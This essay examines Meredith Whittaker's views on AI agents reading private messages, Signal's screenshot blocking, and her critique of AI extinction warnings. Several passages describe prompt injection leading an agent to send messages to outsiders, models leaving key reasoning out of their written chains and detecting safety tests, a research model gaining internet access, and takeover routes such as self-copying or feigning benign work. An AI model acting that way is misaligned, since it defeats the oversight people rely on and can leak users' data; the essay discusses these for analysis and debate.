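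Her argument still has some merit. Once a company has put a call scanner on its phones, it can no longer tell a government that the demand for one is unworkable, and has to say that it refuses. But "a short step" leaves out two large decisions, to report what the scanner finds and to make it compulsory. The fight over Chat Control shows that opponents get a chance to contest both.

### Three technical fixes

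Running the model on the device, as Google did, keeps the data away from the AI company. Whittaker doubts that a model small enough for a phone could handle the concert example. Even if one could, a local agent can still follow a planted instruction, and Recall's database is local too.

Narrower permissions address the problem more directly. Apple's iOS 27.2 lets users stop Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, from reading apps they choose. Klosowski (2026) welcomed the change for EFF in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*. Google's equivalent was cruder at the end of November 2026, because users could turn off Gemini's automatic screen reading only for all apps at once.

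*AI SNITCHES*, by the campaign group Fight for the Future, goes further and proposes that anyone in a private conversation should be able to ban agents from it. That would help the siblings in the Christmas example, who never agreed to anything. It also proposes letting app developers block agents with no user override, which is riskier. Amazon, which has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out, already refuses to let Muse shop on its site. A general veto for developers would give the largest platforms another way to exclude rivals, and Whittaker's own argument about concentrated power is a good reason to worry about that. Limiting the veto to reading private messages would avoid most of this problem.

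The third fix is confidential computing, which processes data in protected hardware designed to keep the server's operator from reading it. Before sending anything, the user's device can check cryptographic evidence of which software the server is running. Whittaker objects that the companies providing such systems still decide how much privacy to offer, if any. She can't object to the technology itself, because Signal uses protected hardware to find which of a user's contacts are on the app without learning who they are.

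Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded Signal, launched an AI chatbot called Confer in December 2025. It encrypts conversations with keys held on the user's device and runs open-weight models inside protected hardware, so that its operators can't read what people ask. At launch, unlimited use cost $35 a month, compared with $20 for ChatGPT's standard paid plan. Users have to trust the chipmakers, and researchers with physical access to servers have extracted secrets from this kind of hardware.

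Confer shows that an AI service can be useful without being able to read its users' conversations. But people choose what to type into a chatbot, whereas an agent looks for the information it needs itself. Although an agent built like Confer could keep messages secret from the company running it, a malicious web page could still trick it into sending them to someone else.

### What Signal's block can do

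Signal has mostly had to rely on blocking screenshots. In May 2025 it turned on a setting in its Windows 11 app that makes Recall's screenshots of Signal come out blank. Signal acknowledged that this could interfere with the screen readers and magnifiers that people with impaired vision use, so it let users switch the setting off.

On 20 November 2026 Signal extended the approach to phones. Whittaker wrote on Bluesky that "OS vendors are integrating agents recklessly" (quoted in Starks, 2026, *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*). On iOS 27 the app now blocks all screenshots by default, to keep Siri AI from reading chats. On Android it starts blocking them only when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Signal didn't block screenshots by default on Android because on many phones they would fail without the app being able to explain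 why.

The screenshot block is useful against the assistants that Apple and Google build into their phones, but it would not have stopped either method that Muse used in the Reuters tests. On Android, Muse read notifications, which the block does not cover, although users can set Signal to leave message text out of them. On the Mac, Signal has no block because it has found no reliable way to prevent screenshots there. Apple, which makes the operating system, has since closed that gap by restricting the accessibility route on Macs.

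Whittaker (2026) wrote in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that agents might still get messages from files on the device despite the block. She asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for a documented way to opt an app out of AI access to screens, files and notifications without impairing the app. She was "cautiously optimistic" about talks with Google and Apple.

A Signal user who has taken every precaution still depends on the devices and settings of everyone else in the chat. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) points out that an AI system may be able to read a group's whole conversation if one member uses a Mac, has switched the protection off, or has an Android phone on which Signal can't detect the assistant.

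## The case against existential-risk warnings

Whittaker's warnings about AI agents concern software that people already use, while her third position is about what AI might do in the future. She thinks people who warn of human extinction are describing the wrong danger. Her X account documents this position less well than the other two.

She doesn't think AI is safe. Her case against the warnings combines four claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others:

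- Stories about AI taking over have no scientific support.
- They distract people from the harm AI is already doing.
- They advertise the companies' products by making them sound more powerful than they are.
- They rank speculative harm to powerful people above actual harm to marginalized people.

### From Hinton to the BBC

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google and began warning that AI could outsmart people and destroy humanity. Whittaker responded that week in a Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, calling his media appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour". She said he hadn't shown up when Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others at Google took real risks to oppose harmful uses of AI.

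Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker interpreted this as a rich man saying that those harms "aren't existential to me". She also said there was no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and that people could still unplug the servers.

At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Whittaker mocked it as tech leaders overpromising their product, according to an account on the AI Now Institute's website. The account doesn't quote her or indicate whether she did this on X, so it is decent evidence of her attitude but not of how seriously she meant it.

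A week later she told the re:publica festival in Berlin that there was no evidence AI was "on the brink of malevolent superintelligence or ever will be". Meyer (2023) reported the talk for Fortune in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* and found her just as dismissive of AI's benefits. Asked about good uses for AI, she said any she could name would require the companies to have different incentives.

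The warnings returned in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted about extinction on X. Whittaker is not known to have replied on X, but she responded in a BBC interview the following month. Mohan (2026) reported the interview in Portuguese in *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'*. Whittaker said that the risk is very real, but that the fear of AI turning on humanity has no scientific basis. She argued that careless use is the more immediate danger. In the Serbian version, Oslobođenje's *Prava pretnja je nesmotrena upotreba veštačke inteligencije, a ne sama AI* (2026), she attributes the horror stories to excited boys.

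Whittaker's conclusion hardly changed between the two interviews, even though AI changed enormously. That makes sense if her objection was always about who controls AI. Her consistency is harder to defend on the claim about science, which should depend on what the systems can do.

### What the people giving the warnings believe

Whittaker's remark about consciousness is a good reply to someone who thinks a chatbot is their friend, but it doesn't answer Hinton, whose argument doesn't depend on consciousness. In interviews that spring he pointed out that many copies of a digital model can share whatever one of them learns, which people can't do. He expected such systems to become much smarter than us, and said there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without having any experiences, so a system could presumably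 outmanoeuvre people without them too.

In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke ranks by plausibility the ways AI researchers say an AI could kill people. It might create and release a pathogen, perhaps using the automated laboratories that companies are now building for medical research. It might start a nuclear war through the military systems that governments are connecting to AI. It wouldn't need to hate people, since it could kill them incidentally, the way a road crew destroys an anthill. Goedecke isn't convinced, and intuitively finds the idea "too silly to credit", but thinks the people who believe it are sincere.

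Coxon had worked in AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He posted that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Constantin (2026) collected other researchers' responses in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw a meaningful risk. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

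These people know the technology well, but they aren't a random sample of experts. People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs making it safe, and a viral post attracts those who agree with it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, quotes answers that are much more divided. One respondent thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is close to Whittaker's view. Another thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out catastrophe.

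### How much scientific support there is

AI has never destroyed humanity, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how often it happens. Hubinger's 10% is a judgment, and another well-informed person could say 0.1% without contradicting any data. Whittaker is right if she means that such numbers have no scientific basis.

That doesn't make the risk safe to ignore. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper replying to a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can disregard it. At a 0.1% chance, a hundredth of Hubinger's figure, expected deaths would still be about eight million. The weakness of this reasoning is that anyone can invent a catastrophe and attach a small number to it. So it matters whether there is evidence for the steps that would lead to this catastrophe, some of which researchers can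 test.

One step is that people fail to notice what an AI system is doing. Developers watch for trouble partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Researchers have repeatedly found that this reasoning can leave out what led to the answer, so a reader may miss it.

Models also sometimes output text during a safety test saying that they seem to be in one. If a model can detect tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

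This scientific evidence supports part of what people warning of extinction have said, but it doesn't establish how likely extinction is. A model that gives an incomplete account of its reasoning isn't necessarily hiding a plan, and one that recognizes a test may behave just as well outside it. A system that escapes notice for a while might still not survive a government's determined attempt to shut it down.

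Whittaker's 2023 point about unplugging the servers was partly tested when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause showed that people can stop a system when they know something is wrong. Goedecke objects that an AI able to build a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself to another data centre, and nobody would give the order to shut it down in time.

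Her first position creates another problem for her here. A few companies own the servers, and she doesn't trust them to put the public ahead of profit. She would therefore expect them to make the wrong decision about whether to switch off a valuable model on suspicion alone.

### "Averaging what's already out there"

According to Constantin, Whittaker said in her June 2026 Bloomberg interview that she doesn't ask chatbots questions because they are "averaging what's already out there". A month earlier, an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946.

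The conjecture is about placing points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives roughly one such pair per point, and a well-chosen grid gives somewhat more. Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs any arrangement could give, and for eighty years nobody found one that exceeded it. The model produced a proof that the limit is wrong, which nine outside mathematicians verified, according to The Decoder.

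The existing literature contained no disproof, so averaging it would not have helped. The model probably combined known techniques, as mathematicians also do, but the combination was new. "Averaging" was already out of date as a general description of what AI can do when Whittaker used the word.

In fairness, Whittaker was talking about chatbots and her own writing, and OpenAI's model was not a public chatbot. Chatbots do tend to write bland prose on familiar subjects. Her reason for not using them is still sound even if her description of them is wrong, because someone who wants to work out an idea has a good reason to try it alone first.

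The disproof doesn't establish that AI could cause extinction, though. People chose the problem, the model didn't need to act in the world or deceive anyone, and experts could check the answer line by line. A takeover would require a system with harmful goals, the means to pursue them and a way to avoid being stopped. A proof in geometry is evidence only about how capable AI is. It removes one popular reason for dismissing the warnings, that a statistical system can only repeat its training data, but doesn't affect the rest of the argument.

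### The Chinese ship

Whittaker's main example of careless use of AI comes from the US military. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) traces the report to the use of AI. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). CNN's four sources said the military made plans to intercept the ship, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

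"We almost went to war with China," Whittaker told the BBC, in translation. She added that a system that does this could not meet any standard of superintelligence. Her claim about war is an exaggeration, or at least a guess. The anonymous sources described plans to intercept a ship, which could have led to a clash, but commanders would have had to make several more decisions before it became a war.

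Even so, the case is good evidence for her view that an unreliable system can be dangerous without being superintelligent. It was enough that the chatbot made a plausible mistake and someone passed it on in a setting where mistakes can start a war, whether or not the chatbot had goals of its own.

The case is much weaker as an argument against the extinction warnings, which are mostly about future systems. Nobody claims that the chatbot in this story was superintelligent. One of the disasters on Goedecke's list is also close to a false alarm between two nuclear powers, except that the AI causes it deliberately. Both sides could support a rule that nobody should act on AI-generated intelligence until someone has checked it against another source.

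Whittaker also directly links Project Maven, the contract she fought at Google, to an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Palantir took over the work after Google dropped it. She told the BBC that the strike relied on this system and on outdated intelligence that marked the school as a military target. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was to blame and that it isn't responsible for the data. The US military has not published its findings, as Oslobođenje notes, so her account may be right but is unproven. A Palantir executive had said earlier in the year that a human always makes the final decision, but this is less reassuring given that people were involved at every stage in the case of the ship and the false report still spread.

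### Whether the warnings distract people

Whittaker told Fast Company that talk of conscious machines was "distracting us from what's real on the ground". If she is right about the public, people who hear warnings that AI could cause human extinction will become less concerned about the harm it does today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw concern away from immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned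 about immediate harms. Participants were generally much more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are strong evidence against the simplest version of her claim, because worrying about one danger doesn't seem to make people worry less about another. But they tested the effect of a few headlines rather than years of coverage, and they measured what individuals think, while much of her complaint is about institutions, which have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

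Whittaker's own press coverage is a small counterexample to the claim that extinction warnings crowd out other concerns about AI. The BBC introduced her as someone with little patience for the doomsayers then dominating the news, and went on to report her views on military AI and encryption. It might have interviewed her without the extinction warnings, but they didn't prevent the coverage.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

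Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes this argument more carefully than Whittaker's joke about overpromising did. Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the risk may be real but says the warnings still sell the product, whether or not anyone intends them to. A customer who believes AI could wipe out civilization will also believe it can handle email. When Serazio was writing, a month after Coxon's post, OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to sell shares in trillion-dollar offerings.

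Some of the warnings came at a cost to the people who gave them, whereas this theory predicts warnings from people who stand to gain. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. He did become famous, though, and he had worked there for only about four months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, was writing about existential risk from AI by 2008, when there was no AI product for such warnings to advertise. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that executives tone down their fears for the press.

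OpenAI's pause is harder to interpret. Going eleven days without training its best models is a serious setback in a race with Anthropic and Google, and a company that was only pretending to be worried would probably have avoided it. But the pause followed a containment failure, so OpenAI also had its reputation and legal position to consider. It shows that the company will accept some setbacks for safety, but is very weak evidence of whether its leaders expect extinction.

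In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding rules on the leading AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules for its own benefit.

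Sacks has a point about the paperwork, because a large company can afford it more easily than a new rival can. But the waiting period would mostly hold back whoever is ahead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. A company interested only in protecting itself would hardly ask for a government to have the power to stop its training. However, Amodei opposes a general pause, which would hurt Anthropic far more, so his proposal is compatible with both real fear and commercial self-interest.

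People can also profit from dismissing the warnings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the extinction camp's position "non-scientific" in a June 2023 essay urging everyone to build AI as fast as possible. Meyer noticed how much Andreessen and Whittaker had in common on this point, although they want opposite things. Whittaker has her own interest in promoting Signal. Such motives can help us decide whose claims to check, but not whether AI is dangerous.

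### Whose harm counts

Whittaker told Slate in 2023 that her core concern was whose danger people take seriously. She said that AI systems already threaten or harm low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argued that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that these harms don't matter until they reach that person. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces the passage.

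This is persuasive as an account of who gets heard. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about AI's harms to marginalized groups, and Hinton's warnings three years later made news around the world. Whittaker said people treated his warnings as true because they came from "the father". His fame and the drama of his message would also explain much of the difference in attention, but he did use some of that attention to rank Gebru's concerns below his own.

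The argument is weaker as an objection to the warnings themselves. Extinction would kill low-wage workers too, and a lesser disaster would probably hit poor people hardest, since they have the least protection. The 2023 signatories also wanted governments to act before the danger arrived rather than wait, which is what Whittaker wants for surveillance.

A disagreement about priorities remains. A faulty system that refuses someone a job or a benefit has certainly harmed that person, while extinction is a guess about a far larger harm. Evidence can narrow the guess, but it can't settle how much weight extinction deserves against the harm already done. In practice, both concerns often call for the same measures. Outside testing and a legal power to stop dangerous systems would help against biased models as well as rogue ones, and both would limit what the companies can decide alone.
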